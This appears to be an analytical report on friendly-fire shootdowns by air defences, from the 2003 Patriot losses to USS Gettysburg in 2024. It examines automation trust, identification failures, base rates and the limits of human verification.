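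The rarity of threats affects how people search as well as how much can be concluded from their answers. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Operators who watch a screen for weeks without seeing an enemy may also miss more threats than the laboratory hit rates suggest.

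The experiments also provide little evidence about threats that the machine fails to identify. Kahn and colleagues could measure only errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. Measuring errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the system has raised no alert, requires a different design. Kaza's operators saw only the objects that the machine referred to them, so they could not correct the classification of a hostile object that it had labelled harmless with high confidence.

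## Accident inquiries: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews twice shot down friendly aircraft that their system had labelled as missiles. Investigators could study crews who believed that a missile was coming at them, a condition no experiment reproduces. But they had only two losses to examine, each with several causes, so their findings are better evidence of how such mistakes happen than of how often they happen.

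### RAF Tornado ZG710

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March, just after it began its descent, a Patriot missile hit it at about 5,500 metres and killed the pilot and navigator. The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They fired in self-defence, and the Ministry of Defence accepted that they had followed their rules of engagement.

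According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot units had no assigned role against aircraft in this war. Their task was to stop ballistic missiles, and the rules also let them defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. If the software had labelled the Tornado an unknown aircraft, this self-defence rule would not have covered the shot. The British board of inquiry concluded that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the system had wrongly labelled a missile.

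The Tornado met the "very broad" criteria for an anti-radiation missile as it began descending towards its base, as every returning aircraft must. A Mode 4 IFF reply would have prevented both the misclassification and the launch, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. Ground crew had checked the transponder before the engines started, and the aircrew had noted that the switches were set correctly. The most likely cause of a transponder failure was a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. Procedures existed for flying without IFF, but a crew could use them only if it knew about the fault.

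Early reports made the aircrew seem more responsible than the board's later findings did. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) repeated a claim that the Tornado had missed the zone set aside for returning aircraft. The board found that the Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights, and that planners might have routed it differently if they had considered the Patriots' positions and firing arcs.

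The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace, and the board thought the missing equipment might also explain why they had not received the Mode 1 codes.

The board did not rank these causes, but it was more confident about the effect of some than of others.

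| Factor | What went wrong | The board's view of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 4 IFF | The aircraft's transponder had a fault | A reply would have prevented the launch |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system | With a delay, the label would probably have changed |
| Communications | The crew lacked the wider air picture | With it, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friend |
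| Mode 1 IFF | The battery had no codes | This made the accident more probable |
| Classification criteria | They covered missiles that Iraq was not known to have | A contributory factor, with no estimate of its size |

The finding on Mode 1 is open to question, because if the power failure disabled the whole transponder, it would not have answered a Mode 1 query either. The communications gap would still have mattered, because headquarters might have known from other sources that a friendly aircraft was there.

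The finding on delay depends on how much time the crew had. The British board put it at about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The board's figure is probably the better guide because it had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, though the two figures may measure different intervals. The crew could hardly have waited for more evidence if they had only ten seconds, but with a minute they could have watched the track for longer and looked for changes in path that an aircraft approaching a runway must eventually make and a missile aimed at a radar would not. If the missile had been real, waiting could have left the crew without time for a second shot.

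*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses the Tornado shootdown to test a method that looks for unsafe interactions between parts of a system as well as for broken parts. The accident suits this method. The transponder was the only equipment known to have failed, the aircrew flew as instructed, and the battery crew obeyed its rules. But the battery was operating without its communications equipment, and the board also blamed a breakdown in planning and communication. Better communication links or a different route might have protected a friendly aircraft even with a failed transponder.

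### The Navy F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby, apparently because they wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley explains that the system could stay in automatic mode and select a target, but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. The weakness of this arrangement was that one order now both prepared the launchers and allowed the software to fire them.

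On 2 April two F/A-18s were flying back past Karbala, in central Iraq, after bombing Baghdad. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the account from an investigation summary by U.S. Central Command, which ran the war. A Patriot battery reported one of the jets to its command centre as an Iraqi missile, and the centre marked the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and judged that it was heading for that battery and the troops it was protecting. The operators became "increasingly confident" that they were all detecting the same real missile.

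The tactical director at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a launch, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The system fired at once, killing the jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to the Post, the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. But CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the American military, agrees with Hawley that the order changed the launchers' status and that the system then fired automatically.

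The two batteries' agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. Both used Patriot radars and software, so a single flaw could cause the same error in both, as with the paired sensors in the earlier calculation. CNA reports that a more independent source, an E-3 radar surveillance aircraft, had tracked both jets and reported them as friendly. The Patriot system listed the jets as unknown and did not match its own tracks to the E-3's. The operator had also not been monitoring the available information on which aircraft were friendly. The Defense Science Board found that the air defences as a whole lacked the communication links and software to combine tracks from different sensors reliably.

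### What the radars may have seen

Central Command did not explain how operators mistook a jet for a much faster missile. According to CNA, the Patriot system misclassified the jet's track as a ballistic missile. Hawley says electromagnetic interference created a separate track where no missile existed. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears its target. Hawley says it searched for the missile, found nothing there, and homed on the nearby F/A-18.

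*An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, by Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggests that such interference could occur when one radar receives another's pulses after they bounce off an aircraft. A stray pulse arriving late would look like the echo of a more distant object. In 0.1 milliseconds, the delay in one of Postol's examples, a pulse travels 30 kilometres, which the radar would convert to 15 kilometres of apparent distance to allow for the journey out and back.

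The false object, or ghost, would appear in the same direction as the aircraft but further away, and therefore higher. If the aircraft was 15 kilometres from the radar and 9 kilometres up, the ghost would appear 30 kilometres away and 18 kilometres up. Postol calculated that for certain aircraft heights and distances between radars, the ghost's height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of a ballistic missile.

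This would make Hawley's version less of a coincidence, because an interceptor sent towards the ghost would fly roughly towards the aircraft. But a ghost's position depends on the radar that detects it, so two widely separated batteries should detect ghosts in different places. That fits poorly with operators' belief that they were watching one missile, unless the system merged the tracks or nobody compared them closely. Postol worked from estimated battery positions, and the title rightly calls the explanation a guess.

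There is much stronger evidence that false tracks appeared than for what caused them. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, reports that a television crew living with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait before the invasion repeatedly saw missile symbols on the displays when there were no missiles. Once, an employee of Raytheon, which makes the Patriot, burst in shouting at soldiers not to shoot, and they said afterwards that they had nearly fired at a Navy F/A-18. According to an internal Army report, similar false tracks had appeared at a battery in Jordan before the war, and nobody had warned units in Kuwait.

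Riggs had left the battalion before White's death and relied on unnamed sources for what happened that night. They said that a battery about 100 miles to the south saw the other F/A-18's label change from "unknown" to "ballistic missile" and received orders to launch. Its officers had more time because they were further back, so they examined the flight data first and held their fire. If this is true, checking speed and height could expose at least some wrong labels. The crew near Karbala had a display that showed the same data, but the missiles launched before anyone could read it.

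The check that would have helped depends on which explanation is correct. If the software mislabelled the jet's own track, the jet's speed should have revealed the error. A ghost with the speed and descent of a missile would have passed that check, and only outside information, such as the E-3's report, could have exposed it. The correct explanation may never be firmly established. Riggs's sources said that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, and the Defense Science Board wrote of the friendly-fire incidents in general that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes.

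An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this judgment relied on hindsight. Central Command later announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Two rates from the same two mistakes

American Patriot units made 11 engagements during the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Those two mistakes were a much larger share of the engagements than of coalition flights.

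| Comparison | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken engagements among all American engagements | 2 of 11 | 18% |
| Coalition flights shot down by Patriots | 2 of about 41,000 | 0.005%, or one in 20,500 |

The first rate is the chance that an engagement was a mistake, and the second is the chance that a Patriot would shoot down a given friendly flight. They differ so much because there were some 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, by the Defense Science Board's count, the imbalance behind the earlier base-rate calculation. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the Patriots had intercepted them all, the same two mistakes would have made up only 0.2 per cent of engagements, though the danger to each flight would have been the same. To keep mistakes below 1 per cent of engagements in the actual war, Patriots could have shot down no more than about one friendly flight in 450,000.

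The rate per flight matters to aircrew, but a commander deciding how far to trust a launch recommendation needs something closer to the rate per shot. That rate is very uncertain because there were only 11 engagements. If each engagement had the same independent chance of being a mistake, a 95 per cent confidence interval for that chance would run from about 2 to 52 per cent.

Neither rate counts wrong labels that did not lead to a launch. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks, and Government Executive describes a third incident, in which a Patriot targeted an American F-16 after its crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover. The F-16's pilot fired on the battery. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot believed it was an enemy missile site. If Riggs's count is roughly right, crews and the other safeguards kept almost every wrong label from leading to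 a launch. Some of those tracks were probably easy to dismiss, so this does not show how well crews handled convincing ones. Still, a study of the two shootdowns alone would make human checking look worse than it was.

### The case for the original design

The Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and one as a probable success, and it judged the missile defence a substantial success overall. None of the attacking missiles killed anyone in the coalition or caused any damage.

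Before the war, planners had good reason to expect worse attacks than Iraq launched. Riggs heard intelligence briefings that predicted heavy attacks with chemical warheads near Karbala. An Army slide that Postol reproduces puts the flight time of Iraq's short-range missiles at about three to four minutes, and a battery's radar covers only part of that flight. In a large raid, a crew that approved each shot separately might have run out of time before approving them all. Hawley, a critic of how the Army used automatic mode, agrees that people could not cope with such an attack without a high degree of automation, and warns that crews who trust the system too little can also cause a failure.

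The two shootdowns killed three people, or one for every three missiles that the Patriots engaged. If those missiles would otherwise have killed an average of at least one person each, deploying the Patriots saved lives. Nobody knows how many would have died, since some missiles might have landed harmlessly. The Board also noted that the Iraqi missiles were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight, although their short range and the need to intercept possible chemical warheads at high altitude made the Patriots' task harder.

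Even a generous estimate of the lives saved does not justify every setting, because the system should be compared with a Patriot that had tighter rules and would still have stopped the same nine missiles. All nine were ballistic, so stopping them is not evidence for the broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles. The Tornado was the only target American crews engaged under those criteria during the war.

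The Board thought that largely automatic operation suited a war with far heavier missile attacks than those in 2003. It recommended more operator control, but also predicted that future wars would probably be more demanding, with missiles and aircraft attacking together. These two conclusions are in tension because operators need time to exercise more control, and a heavier attack would leave them less time.

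### Crews trained to trust the system

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory to find out why Patriot crews had shown what he called an absolute trust in automation. He wanted to know how a crew could be alert for one minute of panic that might come after almost a whole day of boredom. Hawley's team at the laboratory spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiry reports, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train.

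Hawley traced the problem to decisions made years before the war. Designers had automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. The Army assumed that crews would catch these errors, but it never tested that assumption or covered the known errors in training.

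Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 encouraged a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Training consisted largely of drills, which crews could pass by carrying out the steps in the right order. The Army often gave key posts to inexperienced people. Government Executive quotes an Army briefing which found that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of aircraft. Hawley thinks the crews of 2003 did what the Army had taught them. He argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if a person has to press the button.

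This study covers only two accidents, was written by someone who had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, and includes no comparison with crews trained differently. But the British board and the Defense Science Board also found that crews had learned to trust the system. The explanation fits the Tornado shootdown well, because the crew had time to question the label and acted on it. It fits the F/A-18 shootdown less well, because that launch followed directly from a misunderstanding about the control mode. The tactical director did believe the missile was real, but a more sceptical director who did not understand the mode could have given the same order.

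Riggs's sources said that the day after White's death, one battery had lost contact with its command centre when its display showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The crew had authority to fire but no longer believed the system, so they did nothing. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft. The same disbelief would have been disastrous in a real raid, because general suspicion only replaces false alarms with missed threats. Hawley therefore wants crews to learn which situations the software handles badly.

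### What the Army changed, and the later tests

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, first responded to White's death by withdrawing their authority to fire, even in self-defence, and requiring its specific approval for every launch. Hawley thought this effectively removed the Patriots from the war, because a ballistic missile would often arrive before the Air Force approved a launch. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction caused no misses. Similar limits were still in force in 2017.

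The Army later added a control setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to explicitly agree to each engagement (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Launchers no longer have to be kept on standby to prevent an automatic shot, so an order to ready them, like the tactical director's, is again separate from a decision to fire. The setting also restores the semi-automatic default of holding fire, which in a heavy raid could bring back the bottleneck that automatic mode was meant to remove.

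Other changes were meant to give crews better information. A software package, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), addressed many of the faults that had appeared in the war. The Army also tried out a larger fire coordination centre at battalion level, so that decisions would no longer rest with two people in a van. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that it was implementing these recommendations.

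Training changed less. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to their courses and taught crews how to question the system's labels, but the Army did not lengthen the courses much. Hawley's team demonstrated a programme built around repeated practice on difficult cases, with good results. Units could then obtain the additional training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. The Army also kept routinely transferring operators before they became experts.

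Hawley observed that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent" in the first large test of the new software, in 2006 and 2007, as were conditions that could lead to them, such as lost or wrongly matched tracks. But the test crews were poorly prepared, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the software and how much from the training.

The Pentagon's testers reported in *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program* that PDB-6 increased the workload of some operators and required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. They also found that the Patriot worked markedly better with other air-defence systems than it had in 2002, an improvement on one cause of both accidents. But they had only one simulator of the necessary kind and could test only one battery at a time, so the test could not reproduce the situation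 near Karbala, where two batteries and a command centre reinforced one another's mistake.

Training remained a problem with later versions. After the PDB-6.5 test, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, concluded that the system had become too complex for its operators' abilities and training. In 2013 DOT&E found that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements, and that the Army had worsened the problem by transferring many experienced operators out of the test unit shortly before the PDB-7 test. DOT&E's recommendations that had not yet been carried out included exercises with large numbers of different aircraft and a flight test against a target imitating an anti-radiation missile, which is what the software had mistaken the Tornado for in 2003.

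These findings show that the Army was slow to correct the weaknesses in training, but not whether the Patriot became less likely to shoot down a friendly aircraft. Judging that would require the number of mistaken engagements in comparable tests before and after the changes, which the unclassified assessments do not give. Hawley wrote in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for. In April 2018, DOT&E issued its report on the operational test of the next version, PDB-8, but classified the results.

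## Accident inquiries: shootdowns by warships and other air defences

In 2003 the Patriot system's software misclassified friendly aircraft as missiles. The errors behind three other shootdowns came mostly from a crew's reports to its captain, a badly aligned radar, and identification equipment that had stopped working properly, rather than from classification software. In each case, the defenders also had information suggesting that the aircraft was harmless.

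### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iran Air Airbus over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner was on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Fogarty's team reconstructed the encounter from the tapes of Aegis, the ship's radar and weapons system.

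| Time (GMT) | Distance | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 87 km | Aegis detects the aircraft as it leaves Bandar Abbas |
| 06:49 | 74 km | The ship sends its first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 63 km | An operator reports a military IFF code, and others repeat "F-14", a fighter that Iran flew |
| 06:51 | 52 km | The ship announces that it will fire at 37 km; an officer calls out that this may be a commercial aircraft |
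| 06:52 | 37 km | Captain Will Rogers holds fire, and the warnings continue |
| 06:53:45 | 28 km | At about this time, Rogers starts to hear that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | 22 km | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 15 km | The first missile hits |

The crew had seven minutes between detection and the decision to fire, but Rogers knew of a possible threat for only about three minutes and 40 seconds of that. Much of his attention was on the gunboats, a jammed gun, and a turn so sharp that books and equipment fell off the desks. General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command, estimated that Rogers effectively had less than a minute to decide. Rogers did not want the aircraft to come much closer than 18 kilometres, because the ship's defensive missiles became less effective inside that distance and Iran had air-launched missiles with a range of up to 24 kilometres.

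The tapes and the crew's reports disagreed about the aircraft.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Rising throughout, to about 3,800 metres when Rogers fired | Falling in the last half-minute |
| Speed | Rising slowly to about 380 knots | Rising; one operator remembered 445 knots |
| IFF | Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use | Also Mode II, a military mode, with a code linked to Iranian F-14s |
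| Route | Inside a 37-kilometre-wide airway, about 6 kilometres from its centre | Away from the usual line and moving into position to attack |

The IFF mistake came from a manual setting. One operator had a separate unit that accepted replies only from a chosen distance, and had to adjust that distance as the aircraft moved. The operator selected the airliner at take-off and left the unit set to the distance of Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that the unit could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there, because the atmosphere was carrying radio signals unusually far that day. The main Aegis computer, which queried aircraft automatically every minute, received only Mode III from the airliner.

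Another operator repeated the query and also received only Mode III. The check was appropriate and its result was correct, but it changed nobody's mind. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that Iranian military aircraft were known to transmit both Mode II and Mode III, so a Mode III reply seemed compatible with an F-14. The absence of a second Mode II reply should still have weakened the case that the aircraft was an F-14.

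The reports of a descent are harder to explain. They came mainly from a petty officer whose console would have shown a steady climb. Medical officers who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new data to fit an existing belief. Fogarty also considered a simpler possibility, that the petty officer read out decreasing distances and listeners took them for altitudes. Three other crew members supported the petty officer's report, but they may have got the idea from him. Rogers's air-defence adviser had the correct altitude on the console in front of him and did not check it. The large screens that Rogers used could not display altitude.

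Neither lack of time nor automation bias fully explains this failure. Looking at the console would have taken a few seconds. The machine was right, but the crew believed one another instead, so teaching them to distrust automation would not have helped.

Other checks made the aircraft look more suspicious than it was. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, a sailor looked for the flight in the airline timetable and reported finding no such flight. The room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was late.

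The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, examined the radio warnings in its own investigation. UPI (1988) reported that seven were sent on a military distress frequency that the airliner could not receive, and four on a civil frequency that its crew was supposed to monitor. An airliner that cannot receive a warning will not answer it, so its silence is no evidence that it is hostile. A pilot listening to another channel would miss all four civil warnings, so they were not independent tests. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to listen. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body’s Ruling on Airbus Downing*, ICAO also found that only one challenge was specific to this aircraft and that the cruiser could not hear air traffic control.

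The frigate USS Sides, about 33 kilometres away, tracked the same aircraft, and its captain judged it harmless. The aircraft was not going to pass close to Sides, it emitted no military radar signals, and the captain thought F-14s had little ability to attack ships. Two of the frigate's crew believed it was a flight carrying pilgrims and remembered telling the officer in charge, who did not remember hearing it. The inquiry's timeline does not show Sides passing the captain's judgement to Vincennes. The captain of Sides also had an easier decision than the captain of Vincennes, because the aircraft was not flying towards his ship.

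The American naval command in the Gulf had already set a very low threshold for labelling, with a standing instruction that ships label all tracks originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", although more than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the region. Crist ordered a correction. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the F-14 mistake was not critical because the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile" anyway, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. His argument is a reasonable defence of the operator who misread the code, but it moves much of the responsibility to whoever wrote the instruction.

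Crowe considered the other errors one at a time and thought none was likely to have changed the decision to fire. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal", and Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been the only source of information. Crowe's method underestimates the errors' combined effect, because likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose the false Mode II code and the false descent each made the odds that the aircraft was hostile five times higher than the true reading would have. If the errors were independent, together they would raise the odds 25-fold. A commander could plausibly fire because of the two together but not because of either alone.

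### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020 a missile unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. About four hours before the flight left, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq used by American forces. It expected a counterattack and put its air defences on high alert, but kept the airspace over Tehran open.

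The aircraft took off at 6:12 a.m. Tehran time. OPSGROUP, an organisation that tracks risks to flights, quotes Iran's official report as putting the first launch at 6:14:41 (02:44:41 GMT), less than three minutes after takeoff. Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, then head of the Guard's aerospace force, said a few days later that the operator had ten seconds to decide.

Iran's investigators described a chain of errors that began with the radar's alignment. A mobile radar measures direction relative to its own vehicle, so its crew must realign it to north after every move. This crew's alignment was off by 105 degrees, according to the final report (The National's *Iran says misaligned radar led to Ukrainian jet downing* gives the interim figure of 107). An aircraft to the south-east (a true bearing of 145 degrees) would therefore appear to the south-west (250 degrees). The airport lay to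 the south-east, and the attack was expected from the direction of Iraq, to the south-west, so a departing airliner looked like something arriving from that direction.

Every later reading from that radar would have been wrong by the same angle, so the operator needed outside information. The operator tried to get it by reporting the target to a coordination centre, but received no answer. According to WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020), the operator then classed the object as a threat and fired, although Iran's procedures required individual units to have an explicit order before firing.

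This rule evidently depended on the operator obeying it, since the launcher could fire without anyone else's consent. An operator who believed a cruise missile was seconds away would have had a strong motive to disobey.

Information that contradicted the threat label was available nearby. The aircraft's transponder was working and air traffic control was receiving its signals, according to AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020). A military coordination centre had access to civil radar and flight data, but *Command and Control Failures*, part of Canada's review of the shootdown, says Iran never showed whether anyone passed these data to the missile unit. The armed forces had to clear each departure before the engines started, so another part of the military had already approved the flight when the missile unit fired on it.

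Canada lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents in the crash. In the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), a team of officials agreed with much of Iran's description of the operator's actions but disputed its explanation.

| Question | Iran's account | Canada's review |
|---|---|---|
| Was the radar misaligned? | Yes, after the unit moved at 4.54 a.m. | Probably, and nobody corrected it |
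| Was the unit watching earlier departures? | No, it was on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 took off | Probably yes, from just after the move |
| Did the operator have permission to fire? | No | Nothing contradicts Iran's claim |
| Why did the call to command fail? | A communications problem | Possibly an overloaded system; no evidence of jamming |
| What was the main cause? | Unforeseen errors by the missile unit | Failures of planning and command as well as the operator's errors |

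The dispute about standby matters because four airliners left the airport between the unit's move and Flight 752's departure. If Iran is right, the operator saw none of them and had little chance to notice the misalignment. If Canada is right, all four probably appeared to come from the wrong direction, and the unit's commanders missed several chances to notice. It would also mean that the operator or the commanders held fire four times under the same faulty conditions. Neither account fully explains why this flight was singled out, and FlightGlobal calls the reason "hazy".

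Canada's wider criticism does not depend on that dispute. Iran had judged that it was unlikely to misidentify an airliner, placed missile units on high alert beside an international airport, and issued no warning to airlines. Closing the airspace would have removed almost all harmless objects from the radar and made a low threshold much less dangerous.

Neither account is independent. Iran controlled the witnesses and the site, and was investigating a shootdown by its own forces. The Canadian team had no access to either and relied partly on classified intelligence that outsiders cannot check, while its government was preparing to seek reparations. The two accounts' agreement on the misalignment and the unauthorised launch is therefore more convincing than either side's view of who was most to blame.

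### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Its crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile struck. The second jet accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. Marine Corps Times, drawing on the Navy's investigation, reports that the cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

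The ship had good reason to expect missiles. The carrier's aircraft had just attacked targets in Yemen, and the Houthi movement, which controls much of the country, responded sooner than the Americans had expected. The carrier's group shot down two real cruise missiles and two attack drones around that time, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The base rate of real attacks was far higher than in Iraq in 2003, so a low threshold was easier to justify, but it made the safety of returning aircraft depend heavily on identification.

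Several systems used to identify aircraft were failing at the same time. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated IFF faults, in which the ship's displays showed old data or failed to match replies to tracks. Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks, and Marine Corps Times reports that it was down for about three hours that evening. The radar on an airborne early-warning aircraft also had problems.

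The operators on duty did not know that IFF was not working, and this may have mattered as much as the fault itself. Suppose enemies never reply and working equipment misses replies from 5 per cent of friendly aircraft. A missing reply is then 20 times as likely from an enemy as from a friend. If a fault hides 80 per cent of friendly replies, the ratio falls to 1.25. A crew unaware of the fault would overestimate this ratio by a factor of 16.

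The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. They therefore assumed a base rate of friendly aircraft near zero, so even weak evidence of a missile would have seemed convincing. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had not helped plan that day's strikes. Its captain was surprised when commanders reassigned some of the returning strike aircraft to air defence. The two jets wrongly appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly".

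The cruiser had also reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagement. Detecting a missile flying at 300 metres per second 10 kilometres closer to the ship would remove about 33 of the 51 seconds available for verification in the earlier example. A crew may also find an object more threatening when it suddenly appears at short range.

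After the first launch, someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. A military lawyer with the carrier's group noticed friendly symbols on a track previously labelled a missile. The battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes, and TWZ reports that those aboard the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to stop. Because the cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute, only an almost immediate order could have stopped the second launch.

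The investigation held the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, responsible. It called the decision to fire "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" and neither responsible nor prudent. The Navy relieved him in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, also admitted failing to assess the combined risk from faulty equipment and the group's limited proficiency.

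This standard was stricter than the one applied in 1988. Crowe judged Rogers's decision by "what was in his mind at the time", and so excused him for acting on his crew's false reports. The Gettysburg investigation also considered what the captain could have known and corrected, including the condition of the ship's IFF, which means that a commander's duty to verify begins before a track appears.

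The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites too little joint training, weak cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning crew members who speak up against a mistake. It does not mention the equipment faults. Navy officers told reporters that the IFF problem also affected other ships, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis. Some of that work was still under way in December 2025. The Navy also introduced 15 training measures. It has not published error rates from before and after the changes, which would show how much safer friendly aircraft now are.

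### Two losses in 2026

In March 2026 friendly fire brought down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* attributes the incident to Kuwaiti forces, and a fighter pilot reportedly misidentified the aircraft. If so, pilots, like missile crews, can misidentify aircraft, even without a ground battery or warship supplying the label. Replacing automated classification with human judgement would therefore not eliminate false alarms. What else the case can show depends on how much the pilot saw directly and how much came from a display or a controller.

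U.S. Central Command said friendly fire also shot down an F-16 near Iran on 4 December 2026, according to Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran*. That statement alone does not show whether a classification system, a person or a failed data link was at fault.

### Why a person in the chain was not enough

In each of the three main cases, a person decided to fire but had little evidence that was independent of the mistake, so human verification was ineffective. Rogers heard the conclusions of a crew that already believed the aircraft was an F-14. The Iranian operator's radar showed every target in the wrong direction. The Gettysburg's captain relied on a team that did not know its IFF was faulty.

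With another minute, the Iranian operator might have received an answer from the coordination centre. But the most useful checks for that unit and for the Gettysburg were comparing the radar's bearing with a known landmark and testing IFF on an aircraft known to be friendly. Both could have taken place before any target appeared, so they would have used none of the time available during an attack.

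### The alarms that inquiries do not record

Like the Patriot shootdowns, these cases cannot show how often human checking fails, because investigators chose them after it had failed. Suppose that crews in one force reject 99 per cent of false threat labels, while crews in another reject only half. After 1,000 false labels in each force, the first would have fired at 10 harmless aircraft and the second at 500. Every inquiry in both forces would find a person who accepted a wrong label, so the finding that a human decided in every case is to be expected even if human checks usually work.

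Some successful checks appear in the inquiries by chance. Fogarty's report mentions that the day before the Vincennes shootdown, USS Halsey warned away an Iranian F-14 that might have been a threat, and nobody fired. The report records the judgement of USS Sides only because Vincennes destroyed the same aircraft. If Rogers had listened to the officer who suggested a commercial flight, there would probably be no public record of the exchange.

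More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week, or over 50,000 a year, and the American escort operation had been running for about a year when Vincennes fired. One shootdown among so many flights is a low rate, although most of them never flew towards a warship in the middle of a battle. The risk was higher for those that did, but nobody has published a count of them.

The same gap makes it hard to judge individual warning signs. Rogers thought it suspicious that the aircraft was several kilometres from the centre of its airway. To judge how strong this evidence was, an analyst would need to know how often ordinary airliners strayed that far and how often attackers did. An inquiry into one aircraft can establish that the sign was misleading in that case, but not how common it was in either group.

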